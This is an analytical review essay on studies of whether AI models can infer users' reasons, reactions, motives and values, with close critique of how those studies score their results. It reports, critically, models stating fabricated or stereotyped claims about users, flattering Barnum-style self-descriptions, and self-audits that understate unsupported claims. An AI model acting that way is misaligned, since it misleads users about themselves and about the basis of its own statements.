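Jin and colleagues asked three leading models of the time to guess the notes. To guess a reason, the model read the conversation up to and including the message in question and wrote one sentence from the user's point of view. To guess a reaction, it also read the user's next message if there was one. A different model then scored how well each guess matched the note, from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means no meaningful overlap, 2 a vague connection, 3 a partial match that misses the core, 4 a good match with minor gaps, and 5 the same meaning.

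| Model | Reasons (1–5) | Reactions (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.83 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.02 | 2.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.94 | 2.40 |
| Average | 2.93 | 2.54 |

The typical guess was therefore related to the note but missed its main point. The differences between models are hard to interpret because GPT-5.4 judged the other two models' guesses, while those two judged GPT-5.4's.

Jin and colleagues published four guesses that scored 1. In the clearest failure, someone about to go to the gym asked for a quick meal and got a recipe that included microwaveable rice. The user replied, "I don't currently have a microwave. Any other suggestions?" GPT-5.4 treated this practical constraint as a complaint and guessed that the user liked the idea but was partly dissatisfied. But the user's note began with "Wow" and praised the detail, the organization and the nutritional figures.

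The other failures are less clear. A learner asked how to start a motorcycle, then what the switches do, and then "Is it a must for a riders licence". GPT-5.4 guessed that the learner wanted to know whether the licence test covers the switches. The learner's note gave legal reasons for asking, such as avoiding arrest, and also mentioned the safety of people learning alone. Jin and colleagues conclude that the model took "it" to mean the most recent topic and missed the worry about riding without a licence. But many people would make the same mistake, since the words fit either question.

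In another conversation, a student struggling to fit in university, work and hobbies added that people at home kept interrupting to ask for favours. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that the student wanted advice on handling the interruptions. The student wrote in a note that a solution felt close and that mentioning another obstacle would make the plan more personal. Claude's guess was very probably true, but it scored 1 because it described what the student hoped to get by mentioning the interruptions, not why the student mentioned them at that moment. A guess can therefore score low for differing from the note even when it is true of the person.

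### Do the notes add anything?

Guessing the notes is a useful test only if they do more than restate the messages. Jin and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could tell messages from the reasons in the notes almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 where chance is 0.5. But messages are mostly requests and reasons are mostly explanations, so the classifier could have relied on that difference in form.

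A better test is whether the notes help predict the user's next message. The three models predicted it once from the conversation alone and once with the notes added. A judge model scored the predictions from 0 to 100, where 25 means a vague connection and 50 a partial match.

| Model | Conversation only | Conversation and notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.4 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.1 | 28.9 |
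| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.3 | 35.5 |
| Average | 21.6 | 30.6 |

In the Paris conversation, all three models at first predicted that the user would go along with the itinerary. When given the notes, they all predicted that the user would ask for a shorter list.

The notes clearly help, but it is less certain how much. The test included only notes that a model had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for how much they revealed beyond the conversation. Participants could also write notes at any time, even after their ten minutes ended, so some may have described a reaction only after typing the next message. Jin and colleagues recorded when each note was written but don't report excluding late ones.

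Even an accurate note of what someone is thinking is not enough to predict what they will choose to say. A user who wanted to learn piano noted that the replies had too many bullet points, and Gemini predicted that the user would ask for paragraphs. The user instead asked for advice on jazz and classical music and never mentioned the formatting.

Jin and colleagues also used the notes for training. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies that had disappointed users, using either the user's note or follow-up message as a guide. They then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to prefer the rewrites to the originals. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests on which a judge model compares answers, the small model's win rate rose from 24.6% to 47.9% with the notes and to 44.0% with the follow-up messages. Training on rewrites from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, raised it to 41.8%.

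All three versions learned from GPT-5.4's writing, which may account for much of their improvement over the original model. The notes also supplied 1,000 training examples, against 450 from the follow-up messages. Jin and colleagues reasonably treat the larger number as one of the benefits of collecting notes, but it means the experiment can't show that a model learns more from a note than from a message. The number of examples doesn't explain all the differences, though, since the WildChat version also had 1,000 and did worst of the three. A higher win rate on Arena-Hard also means better answers to strangers' requests, which doesn't show that the model had become better at working out what a particular user was thinking.

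### What a score of 2.93 can bear

Jin and colleagues conclude that thoughts are difficult for models to infer. We can't tell whether this is a weakness of the models without knowing how well anyone could do with the same text. The study doesn't report any guesses by people, or a score for a stock reason that would suit almost any message.

Suppose that a proportion $P(r \mid c)$ of the people who reach the same point $c$ in a conversation have reason $r$ for their next message. If a correct guess scored 5 and a wrong one scored 1, the best possible guesser would average

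$$S^{*} = 1 + 4\max_r P(r \mid c).$$

A perfect guesser would score 2.8 if the three possible reasons had probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25%, and 2.93 if the most common reason had a probability of about 48%. The real judges gave partial credit, so these scores don't estimate the true limit. They only show that a score near 3 could come from a poor guesser or from an excellent one who lacked the necessary information.

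GPT-5.4 rated how fully each user's message expressed the reason behind it, on a similar scale. The average was 3.22, higher than any of the three models scored for its guesses. The two ratings measure slightly different things, so the comparison is rough, but a program that simply restated the message might have done about as well as the models.

A stock answer might also do well on reactions, since 72% of them were approving. If a program always guessed "I liked this, it was clear and detailed", and scored 3 on every approving note and 1 on the rest, it would average $0.72 \times 3 + 0.28 \times 1 = 2.44$, compared with the models' 2.54. The scores of 3 and 1 are invented, but the real test would be easy to run.

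The swap test would be even more informative. A judge could score each guess against the user's own note and against notes from other people who had sent nearly the same message. Jin and colleagues have released the data, so other researchers could run this test and also ask people to guess the notes.

### How well people read each other

Psychologists have long tested a similar ability in people, usually with a method developed by William Ickes and described by Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024). A person watches a video of a conversation they have just had and reports what they were thinking or feeling at certain moments. Other people watch the same video, which stops at those moments, and write down their guesses. Judges then rate how closely the guesses match the reports.

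People are not very good at guessing what someone was thinking during a conversation. In a 2011 Meet Innovators interview, *What Are The Evolutionary Reasons For Not Having 100% Empathy?*, Ickes said that strangers average about 20% of the possible points and close friends about 30%. He put the baseline at about 5%, which people can reach by knowing the general theme of the conversation and applying stereotypes. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, men averaged 20% when guessing their partner's thoughts.

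Hall and Schmid Mast (2007), in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, had 197 students guess the thoughts and feelings of people who were arguing about influential films. The students averaged 6.87 points out of 32, or 21%. The marking was fairly generous, and a student who wrote "calm, just listening; no emotion" got half marks when the correct answer was "BORED!" The speakers' words helped the students most, followed by their tone of voice and then how they looked.

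Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the models' *ThoughtTrace* scores were about 48 for reasons and 39 for reactions. These scores don't show that models understand strangers better than close friends understand each other. The reason for sending a typed request is usually close to the request itself, so it is probably easier to guess than a thought like "Why am I doing this?", which came from the film study. The two studies also used different judges and marking rules.

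Psychological research also shows that guesses about a person's thoughts can be accurate even when they draw on stereotypes of a group. Hodges and Kezer (2021), in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, asked 326 White American students to guess the thoughts of men from the Middle East during filmed interviews. The students' accuracy averaged only 9%. Those whose guesses stayed closer to what the men were saying did better, but so did those whose guesses were more stereotyped. The researchers had expected stereotypes to hurt accuracy, and they suspect that the stereotypes students reported were milder than they had assumed. A model could also raise its score by relying on stereotypes.

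Two studies compare models and people on the same material. Zhu, Chong and colleagues (2024), in *Reading Users' Minds from What They Say*, collected comments from 24 people about products they had bought or planned to buy. These customers also reported their goals, from practical steps with the product to the kind of person they wanted to be. GPT-4 and 20 people with design backgrounds then inferred those goals from the comments. GPT-4 matched the designers and did better on some of the goals. Asking it to first imagine the customer's perspective did not improve its results overall.

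The comparison with designers was not very demanding, since 45% of them had little or no experience of user research. Zhu and colleagues also measured accuracy by converting the texts into lists of numbers and comparing their directions. Two descriptions of a phone charger can score well on that measure just because they share a topic. In *Reading between the lines*, Oded, Rubin and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude and Gemini on transcripts of people telling emotional stories from their own lives. The models judged the storytellers' emotions at least as accurately as people did. Naming an emotion is easier than explaining why someone sent a message, but the two studies make it plausible that people would also have struggled with the *ThoughtTrace* notes.

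Someone who cannot infer a thought can sometimes ask about it. *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* (Schroeder, Husman and Hodges, 2025) describes asking students to say what they are thinking as a well-supported teaching method. Chatbots can ask too, but one *ThoughtTrace* participant who wanted help with anxiety at night got question after question. The participant noted, "It always ask me questions", and then asked the chatbot why it didn't offer solutions instead.

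### Inferring motives from four days of screenshots

A single conversation contains little evidence about why a person does things, so Zhao and colleagues gave their *Behavior Latticing* system several days of screenshots, taken by a program that participants installed on their computers. One model described the screenshots, and another looked for patterns.

The system works in three layers. The bottom layer contains plain observations of what the user did. In the middle layer, a model groups observations from the same day that seem to recur or conflict, and proposes a motive to explain each group. In the top layer, it does the same with motives from different days. One observation can support several explanations. For example, volunteering for extra work might suggest that the user habitually takes on too much when it is grouped with a crowded calendar, or that they are putting off harder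 tasks when it is grouped with unfinished ones.

In Zhao and colleagues' running example, an academic called Amy asks ChatGPT to make a paper more theoretical and then rejects the result as "too pretentious". From this and similar exchanges, the system infers that she wants to appear sophisticated but worries about seeming inaccessible.

Nine participants rated statements about themselves, half from this system and half from General User Models, an earlier system that mostly records facts and preferences. They rated each statement from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree) on whether it was accurate and whether it revealed something important about who they were. The earlier system recorded that one participant used a particular timer website when working. The new system inferred that her productivity tools showed an intention to work but did not always direct what she did.

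| Average rating (−3 to +3) | Earlier system | *Behavior Latticing* |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.72 | 1.30 |
| Reveals something important | −0.37 | 1.17 |

The gain in depth is large. Zhao and colleagues say it came without a loss of accuracy, because the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.08$). But average accuracy did fall, and with only nine participants, the study could easily have missed a real loss.

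The Barnum effect is a bigger problem, because participants judged accuracy by whether they agreed with the statements. One statement said that a participant applying for doctoral programmes was confident when helping others but avoidant about decisions on her own career. That may be true of her, but many other applicants would probably agree with it too. In the main evaluation, nobody rated statements written for another participant, so the results can't show how much of the agreement was specific to the person.

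Participants in a second study were often impressed. One thought a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion. Another learned that he judged himself by outside measures when the system connected his habits of checking Instagram likes, programming rankings and his peers' salaries. He knew about each habit but would not have connected them. That inference depends on an unusual combination of details, so it is more likely to be a real insight than a remark about taking on too much.

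Other participants found mistakes. The system inferred that one man's cooking with friends was harming his research, which made him wonder whether he had a problem. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was bad. Another participant found some statements skewed because the system had data on her only from spring break.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the inferred motives led to better help. Twelve other people rated 140 suggestions for tasks an AI agent could do for them. Suggestions based on the motives scored 4.60 out of 7 for addressing underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for suggestions based only on the task, and both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. For someone writing a report, the suggestion based only on the task was an outline with sources, while the one based on motives was a plan of small steps and breaks to discourage switching to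 social media. These ratings are better evidence than agreement with a description, but they still depend on the users' own view of what they need.

*ThoughtTrace* avoids one weakness of this approach because its participants never saw the models' guesses, so they couldn't be persuaded to agree with them. But it gives a model no credit for noticing something the person had missed. Another check uses digital twins, which are models given one person's data and asked to answer as that person would. Their answers can be compared with those the person has already given.

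### Do people know their own reasons?

Both studies measure accuracy against what people report about themselves. Hodges and colleagues argue that there is hardly any alternative for passing thoughts and feelings, since only the person has them. People's reports of why they did something are less reliable.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot observe the causes of their own behaviour and instead explain it using common ideas about what causes what. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked.

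Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who only read about a situation often gave the same explanations as the people who had been in it. If people explain themselves using common ideas, a model trained on a large amount of human writing should predict their explanations well. A close match would then show that the model's prediction and the person's explanation reflected the same theory, which could still be wrong.

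Smith and Miller (1978) objected that some of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments asked people about influences they had no fair chance of detecting, because the effect only showed up when researchers compared different groups. They argued that researchers should ask when people have access to their mental processes, rather than whether they ever do. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can report accurately on what they are paying attention to, especially at the time, but are less reliable when asked later to explain themselves. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know more than observers do about their own plans, feelings and past.

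The most reliable *ThoughtTrace* notes are therefore probably those about goals and immediate reactions, such as needing a study plan for a medical exam or finding a reply too long. Participants could write these down during the conversation. Notes that explain why a person changed the subject or kept asking about something deserve less trust. Some purposes also form only as a conversation goes on, so the person may have had no settled reason to report.

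Jin and colleagues describe the notes as "thoughts-as-reported" and warn that people who know they will have to explain themselves may form clearer intentions or stronger preferences than they otherwise would. They also point out that the notes leave out anything people can't consciously access. The instructions may have made the first problem worse by telling participants that the researchers would evaluate the quality of their notes. Participants also had to think of a task for a paid study, so some of their requests may have mattered less to them than real ones would.

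One of the published failures shows that a person's report of their own thoughts can be accurate but incomplete. A man asked for a three-day exercise plan and got one with a long section on nutrition, including a daily target of 2,200 to 2,500 calories. He complained in his note that he hadn't asked for nutrition advice, but then asked the chatbot for a diet of 2,200 calories a day. Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed that he was satisfied with the plan and the calorie target, and its guess scored 1. The extra advice presumably did annoy him, as he said, but he seems to have used it anyway.

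## When people ask about themselves, are the answers true of them?

In October 2024, the newsletter writer Tom Morgan suggested on X that people ask ChatGPT to use all their past conversations to tell them one thing they might not know about themselves. Many users found the answers moving, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, shared the idea with the words "love this", as VentureBeat reported. People who use Morgan's prompt read a description of themselves before deciding whether it is true, unlike the participants in *ThoughtTrace*.

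In *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison warned people not to trust the feeling of insight they got from ChatGPT's answers about them. The prompt he tried implied that ChatGPT had been learning about users' personalities as they chatted. At the time, it kept only a short list of notes from earlier chats, and Willison usually had the notes switched off. His list contained little more than the facts that he wrote Python on a Mac, gave talks, ran several open-source projects and was setting up a test version of a website. From this, ChatGPT told him that he had a natural ability to build tools "both technically robust and unexpectedly resourceful".

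VentureBeat's writer disagreed, reasoning that ChatGPT must have used its stored notes because it mentioned that the writer was a journalist. But the writer had told ChatGPT this, so the mention shows only that the notes reached the model. Willison advised people to read their stored notes before asking, so that they can recognize which parts of the answer repeat what they told the chatbot. In his own answer, almost everything else was praise. He accepted that someone who had confided in ChatGPT for longer might get a better-grounded answer.

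### One profile for a whole class

Willison attributed the appeal of these answers to the Barnum effect, in which people take vague descriptions of themselves for accurate ones. The psychologist Bertram Forer published the classic demonstration in 1949. He gave his 39 students a personality test and, a week later, handed them all the same personality sketch, which each student believed was their own. He had put it together mostly from an astrology book. It described the reader as someone who wanted other people to like them and tended to be self-critical, among other things. The students rated how well it described them from 0 to 5, and the average was about 4.3.

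Forer's class is an extreme case for the swap test. Every student had the same text, so swapping the texts would change nothing, and the advantage $D$ of the right pairing over a random one is zero. The students still rated the fit at 4.3 out of 5 on average.

The students weren't necessarily wrong about themselves, because most people do want others to like them. Their mistake was to treat a true description as evidence that the test had discovered something about them. Suppose a statement is true of a proportion $q$ of all people. A writer who knows you will get it right with a probability of at most 1, and a writer who is guessing will get it right with probability $q$. Finding that the statement is true of you therefore multiplies the odds that the writer knows you by at most

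$$\frac{P(\text{true of you} \mid \text{writer knows you})}{P(\text{true of you} \mid \text{writer is guessing})} \le \frac{1}{q}.$$

If a statement that is true of 85% of people is also true of the person asking, the odds that the model is modeling that person rise by a factor of less than 1.2. If the statement is true of only one person in 20, the odds can rise by a factor of 20. "You can be hard on yourself" is an example of the common kind. "You finish every part of a form except the one where you must profess a passion for research" is true of far fewer people, so it would have given the pharmacist with the unfinished application evidence that the model had detected something about them.

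### Good news seems truer

People also tend to rate the same description more highly if they believe someone wrote it for them, according to earlier research reviewed in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024). Lee tested whether something similar happens with predictions that supposedly come from AI.

The 238 people in the analysis gave the time and place of their birth, took a short personality test and played an investment game. Over ten rounds, they divided $10,000 of pretend money among high-, medium- and low-risk options. Lee told them that astrology, personality analysis and an AI model would each use this information to predict how they would invest in future. In fact, the predictions were generic statements prepared before the experiment. Half of the participants, chosen at random, read that they made rational decisions and could expect above-average returns,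 while the rest read that they were impulsive and could expect below-average returns.

| Average rating (1–7) | Positive prediction | Negative prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 4.89 | 3.70 |
| Personalized | 5.18 | 3.70 |
| Reliable | 4.07 | 3.32 |
| Useful | 4.34 | 3.61 |

In a statistical model that adjusts for other differences between participants, positive AI predictions scored 5.20 for validity on a scale from 1 to 7, and negative ones scored 3.83. Lee describes this as a 36% increase, but the percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the same seven answers ran from 0 to 6, the increase would be 48%. The difference of 1.4 points is easier to interpret. Participants moderately agreed that positive predictions were valid but rated negative ones just below the midpoint, so people who received negative predictions mostly didn't accept them.

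Lee attributes the gap to people's preference for favourable statements. That is probably part of the explanation, but the positive prediction may also have been more accurate. Participants had just spent ten rounds investing, and if most of them had played cautiously, the positive prediction described them better. Lee calls the predictions false, but they were assigned at random, so some must have been true. Comparing each rating with how impulsively the participant had played would help to separate the effect of flattery from that of accuracy.

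The label also affected the ratings. People rated the astrology version about 0.7 points less valid than the AI version, and the personality version about the same as the AI version, although the three differed mainly in their opening lines. People who believed the astrology predictions also tended to believe the AI predictions, as did people with stronger paranormal beliefs. Some of this may only reflect that certain people give high ratings to everything, especially when the texts are so alike. People with a more analytical thinking style were not clearly less likely to believe the predictions.

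Unlike Lee's participants, who read a fixed text, people who use a chatbot for fortune-telling can keep asking until they like the result. In *Divination by Prompt*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 232 posts and 23,340 comments on the social network Xiaohongshu about divination with the Chinese model DeepSeek, and interviewed 32 users and professional diviners. Among commenters who took a clear position, more believed in the readings than did not. Believers often defended a reading's accuracy by pointing to details that matched their lives or to later events that seemed to confirm it. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026) examined posts about a range of chatbots and found that the most common emotional reaction, present in 34% of the posts, was surprise that a prediction had matched reality. People whose readings matched nothing presumably had less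 reason to post.

Some DeepSeek users checked its readings by repeating a question or asking several models. These checks can expose random answers but not Barnum statements, which will keep appearing because they are true of nearly everyone.

### A month of chat and a values questionnaire

A questionnaire that people fill in themselves gives a firmer standard than their reaction to a description. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people in their twenties chatted for about a month with Day, a bot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Day was instructed to behave like a curious friend, with no mention of values. The participants sent an average of 159 messages about their jobs, families, games and dinners. They also filled in a standard 57-item questionnaire covering 19 values. Each item described a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to be wealthy, and respondents rated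 how similar they were to that person from 1 to 6.

A model then read each person's chats and answered the 57 items on that person's behalf. It matched the participant's answer exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Its scores for the 19 values had a rank correlation of about 0.58 with the participants' own. At the end, 13 of the 20 participants said AI can understand human values.

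A program with no information about the participants would also get fairly good figures. Even if people's answers were spread evenly across the six options, always answering 5 would come within one point half the time. The correlation could also be high without information about each participant. If most people rank caring for their friends above owning expensive things, a profile of the average person will correlate with nearly everybody's.

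Yun and colleagues also report a statistic that comes much closer to the swap test. It is a version of kappa that penalizes large errors more than small ones:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error, predictions with their own answers}}{\text{average squared error, predictions with random answers}}.$$

The random pairing pairs each prediction with an answer about the same value from anyone in the study. If the predictions fit the people they were made for no better than they fit the others, $\kappa$ is zero.

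| Value | Within one point | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Freedom to develop one's own ideas | 74.6% | 0.01 |
| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Protecting one's public image | 50.8% | 0.07 |

For freedom of thought, three-quarters of the predictions were close, but they would have been just as close for another participant. Most of these young people presumably valued their own ideas highly, and the model predicted high scores. Its predictions were close less often for humility, but it distinguished people better on that value than on any other. Across all 19 values, $\kappa$ averages about 0.25, so the model captured some differences between individuals.

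The model's predictions were probably no more accurate than giving everyone the average answer. Suppose the predictions and the real answers have the same average and the same variance, $\sigma^2$. Pairing them at random then gives an average squared error of $2\sigma^2$, while giving everyone the average answer gives $\sigma^2$. The model would therefore need a $\kappa$ above 0.5 to have the smaller error, and it didn't reach that for any of the 19 values. The threshold would be lower if its predictions varied less than people's answers did, and the average answer isn't known without a survey. A comparison with an average person would settle the matter, but Yun and colleagues' main results don't include one.

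Some of the model's errors were systematic. It overestimated how much people valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition and power. It also assumed that people didn't care about topics they hadn't mentioned. One man had never discussed national security with Day, so the model rated its importance to him at 2 out of 6, although he had rated it 5. When he read the model's explanation, he began to doubt his own answer and said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Another participant had mentioned a cheap but good kebab, and the model used this as evidence that wealth didn't matter to him.

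His chats did mention the kebab, so the model misread something he said rather than inventing it. It made a similar error with a woman who had written that she existed "as if I'm embarrassed to exist". The model concluded that avoiding shame was extremely important to her. She gave it 3 out of 6 and explained that she didn't really care what other people thought of her. Someone who had read only her messages might easily have made the same mistake.

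The questionnaire isn't a perfect standard either. Several participants found that they had misread an item, and one said that Korean respondents tend to choose the middle of a scale. In a blind comparison of two charts, one from the questionnaire and one from the model, 15 of the 20 participants said the questionnaire's chart better represented their values, and five chose the model's. Those five may have had good reasons, but the man who changed his mind about national security shows that a fluent explanation can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer about themselves. Yun and colleagues studied how people perceive such systems, and they don't treat the 13 participants' conviction as a measure of accuracy.

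### Replies written for somebody else

The same study checked whether people would accept any reply as being like them. Participants answered five questions, two about wealth and community and three they had chosen themselves for getting to know a new friend. A model then wrote four replies to each question. It based one on the participant's chats, one on their questionnaire scores, one on random scores for the same values, and one on the opposite of the beliefs it had inferred for the participant. Participants rated how much each reply was like them, from 1 to 6, without knowing which was which.

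| Basis of the reply | Wealth | Community | Own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Participant's questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite values | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

People didn't accept everything, and they rejected the opposite persona most firmly on the questions they had chosen. The random persona still scored close to the midpoint of the scale. When Yun and colleagues convert the ratings to percentages, the chat-based replies score 77% overall and the random ones 51%, so the baseline for the 77% is 51% rather than zero. Some participants said they gave the random replies middling marks because the replies were pleasant and general.

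The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison, because the model received scores for 19 values both times and only the owner of the scores differed. People rated the replies based on their own scores about a point higher, so they could recognize their values in the model's prose. But they had supplied those values, so this doesn't show that the model could infer them.

The chat-based replies are a better test of inference, but the model also copied the participants' writing style and details such as a fear of heights. Participants judged style and opinion together, so a reply could score well for sounding right while misstating what they believed. Nobody rated a reply written for another participant, which would have shown how much the score depended on tailoring the reply to the individual.

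Individual reactions also suggest some caution about the ratings. One man gave full marks both to a reply in his own persona and to one in the opposite persona, and explained that the two weren't contradictory. The model wrongly guessed an introverted personality type for a woman who considers herself an extrovert. She still thought the guess was fair, because it was based only on how she came across in a chatroom.

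### Three facts and a flat

When a model has little evidence about a person, it can describe them vaguely or make something up. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured *over-inference*, or asserting things about a user that the evidence does not support. They created 150 imaginary users with 15 attributes each and told twelve models only three facts about each user. Each model performed six tasks for every user, and Claude Opus 4.7 classified the 143,616 claims the models made.

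One of the invented users, Alex Chen, is a software engineer at a Seattle startup who went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over his coffee. Claims about him fall into four types.

| Type | Relation to the three facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates a fact | He enjoys rock climbing |
| Reasonable | Adds one common-sense step | He lives in or near Seattle |
| Stereotype | Relies on what is typical of a group | His flat has a modern, functional design |
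| Fabricated | Has no basis in the facts | He wants to meet someone who shares his passion for adventure |

The rate of over-inference is

$$\text{OI} = \frac{\text{stereotype} + \text{fabricated}}{\text{all claims}},$$

so a reply consisting of these four claims would score 50%.

All twelve models had rates between 35% and 49%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, at 35.1%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 35.4%. The rate was 38.5% for GPT-5.5 and 48.7% for the small model Qwen3-8B. On average, 31% of the claims were fabrications and 11% were stereotypes. A person who checked 400 claims without seeing the judge's labels agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was supported. The judge comes from the same family as Claude Opus 4.6, which may have helped that model slightly.

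An unsupported claim can still be true. Suppose a model knew only that the pharmacist worked in a hospital, and told her that night shifts were wearing her down. Sun and colleagues' judge would probably call this a stereotype, but it would be true of her. A reasonable inference from what someone says can also be wrong, as it was for the woman who had written about embarrassment. The judge had access to the users' full profiles, but the over-inference rate measures whether a model had grounds for its claims, not whether the claims matched those profiles.

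Models made more unsupported claims about users who fitted a common stereotype than about users who defied expectations, such as a male kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts weights (44.8% against 37.0%). All twelve models showed this difference. Users who fit a stereotype get more guesses based on it, and those guesses are also most likely to be right about them, so these users may well be impressed.

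### When a task invites invention

The rate depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 28.5% |
| Choose a birthday present | 27.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives the top of this range as 59%.)

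One objection is that several of these tasks ask the model to make things up. Nobody can describe a stranger's flat from three facts about work, climbing and a cat, and someone who asks what a model *thinks* their home looks like presumably knows that it will guess. Sun and colleagues also told the models to be specific and personal, and asked for a "convincing" letter of recommendation. A model that invented no achievements would have written a more honest letter but done the task badly.

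The scoring makes the problem worse. The judge counted a claim as unsupported even if the user's request implied it. For example, after a user asked for an itinerary, the statement that the user was planning a weekend trip counted as fabricated. Sun and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that a system has no privileged access to what the user intends, but they concede that it makes their figures an upper bound for tasks of this kind. The rule is hard to defend in this example, because asking for an itinerary is good evidence that someone is considering a trip. The four types also don't separate guesses presented as guesses from guesses stated as fact, a difference that matters a great deal to the reader.

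The average of 42% is therefore little help in estimating how often models invent things in ordinary conversation. The results for the birthday present are harder to dismiss, because a model can do that task well using only the facts it was given, for example by suggesting a chalk bag to Alex because he climbs. Even so, between 22% and 34% of the claims in this task were unsupported, depending on the model. The question about stress is the closest to what people ask about themselves, and its rate ranged from 34% to 45%. An honest answer would have been that three facts aren't enough to tell what worries someone most, perhaps followed by a question.

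### Can a model tell what it guessed?

Models seem better at separating evidence from guesswork than these replies suggest. When Sun and colleagues asked the same models to list what they could infer from the three facts and give their reasons, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims incorrect. The rates are low partly because listing is an easier task, since a model can include only safe statements. But they still suggest that the models could have left more guesses out of their replies, or at least marked them as guesses.

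After a model finished a reply, the researchers also had it list its own claims about the user and sort them into the four types. The table compares these self-audits with the judge's verdicts for six of the twelve models.

| Model | Unsupported, by its own audit | Unsupported, by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
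| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Sun and colleagues found that, across the twelve models, those that flagged fewer of their own claims as unsupported tended to make more unsupported claims, with a rank correlation of −0.60. But the sample is small, and several of the models come from the same companies. The 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so the data are also compatible with no relationship. Without two older, smaller models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, the correlation weakens to about −0.33. The researchers call the result exploratory and suggest that some models may apply the word "reasonable" more loosely than others. The safer conclusion is that a low figure in a model's own audit is no evidence that it makes fewer unsupported claims than other models.

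Audits looked more useful for comparing replies by the same model. Given one reply that the judge rated worse than the model's median and one that it rated better, the model's own audits put them in the right order 58% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the comparison mixes all six tasks, so a model could do well just by reporting more guesses in descriptions of flats than in suggestions for presents, even if its audits couldn't identify the riskier of two descriptions. The audits and the judge also divided replies into claims differently, with GPT-5.5 listing about 34 claims in an average reply and the judge listing 12, so the study can't show how often a model correctly identified a particular guess.

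Models' reports about themselves have a similar weakness. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves (a correlation of 0.24) than when asked about AI agents in general (0.28).

Losing track of which details about a user were guesses matters more when a chatbot stores them. In a small pilot with two of the invented users, Sun and colleagues had each model update a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 removed only 0.4% of its inferred attributes per round, and its profiles grew from an average of 18.5 after the first round to 125 after the eighth. The instructions encouraged this growth, since models had to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. GPT-4o mini ended with 27 inferred attributes under the same instructions.

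The models sometimes dropped an entry, but the researchers found no case where a model did so because the user had contradicted it. In the second round, GPT-5.5 recorded that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle". In the seventh, the user described visiting a big city for the first time, for fun, and GPT-5.5 kept the entry. Sun and colleagues recommend that systems label each stored note as stated by the user, inferred by the model from stated evidence, or unsupported. Users who followed Willison's advice and read their notes would then know which ones to question.

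## Does more information about a person make predictions individual?

A stored profile could contain no unsupported claims and still predict poorly what the person will say next. Researchers test this by building digital twins from people's survey answers or interviews. Each person and their twin answer the same new questions separately, so nobody has to judge whether the twin's answers sound convincing.

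### Two ways to score a twin

One measure, usually called accuracy, is how close the twin's answers come to the person's:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{average distance between the two answers}}{\text{range of the scale}}.$$

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is $1 - 1/6 = 0.83$. The other measure is the correlation across people, which measures whether the people who gave higher answers to a single question tended to have twins that also gave higher answers.

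The two can come apart completely. Suppose four people answer a question on that scale, and two sets of twins try to match them.

| | Person's answer | Twins that give everyone the average | Twins that are always 2 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Carla | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Dev | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| **Accuracy** | | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| **Correlation** | | 0 | 1 |

The twins that give everyone the average have the higher accuracy, yet their answers contain no information about any individual. Swapping Ana's twin for Dev's would not change their score. Their correlation is strictly undefined because their answers never vary, and researchers count it as zero. The other twins are wrong about all four people but rank them perfectly. Subtracting 2 from every answer would make them exactly right, while no such correction could help the twins that give the average. Correlation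 is therefore the more informative measure of whether predictions are individual, though a twin also needs accuracy before anyone can rely on its answers about a particular person.

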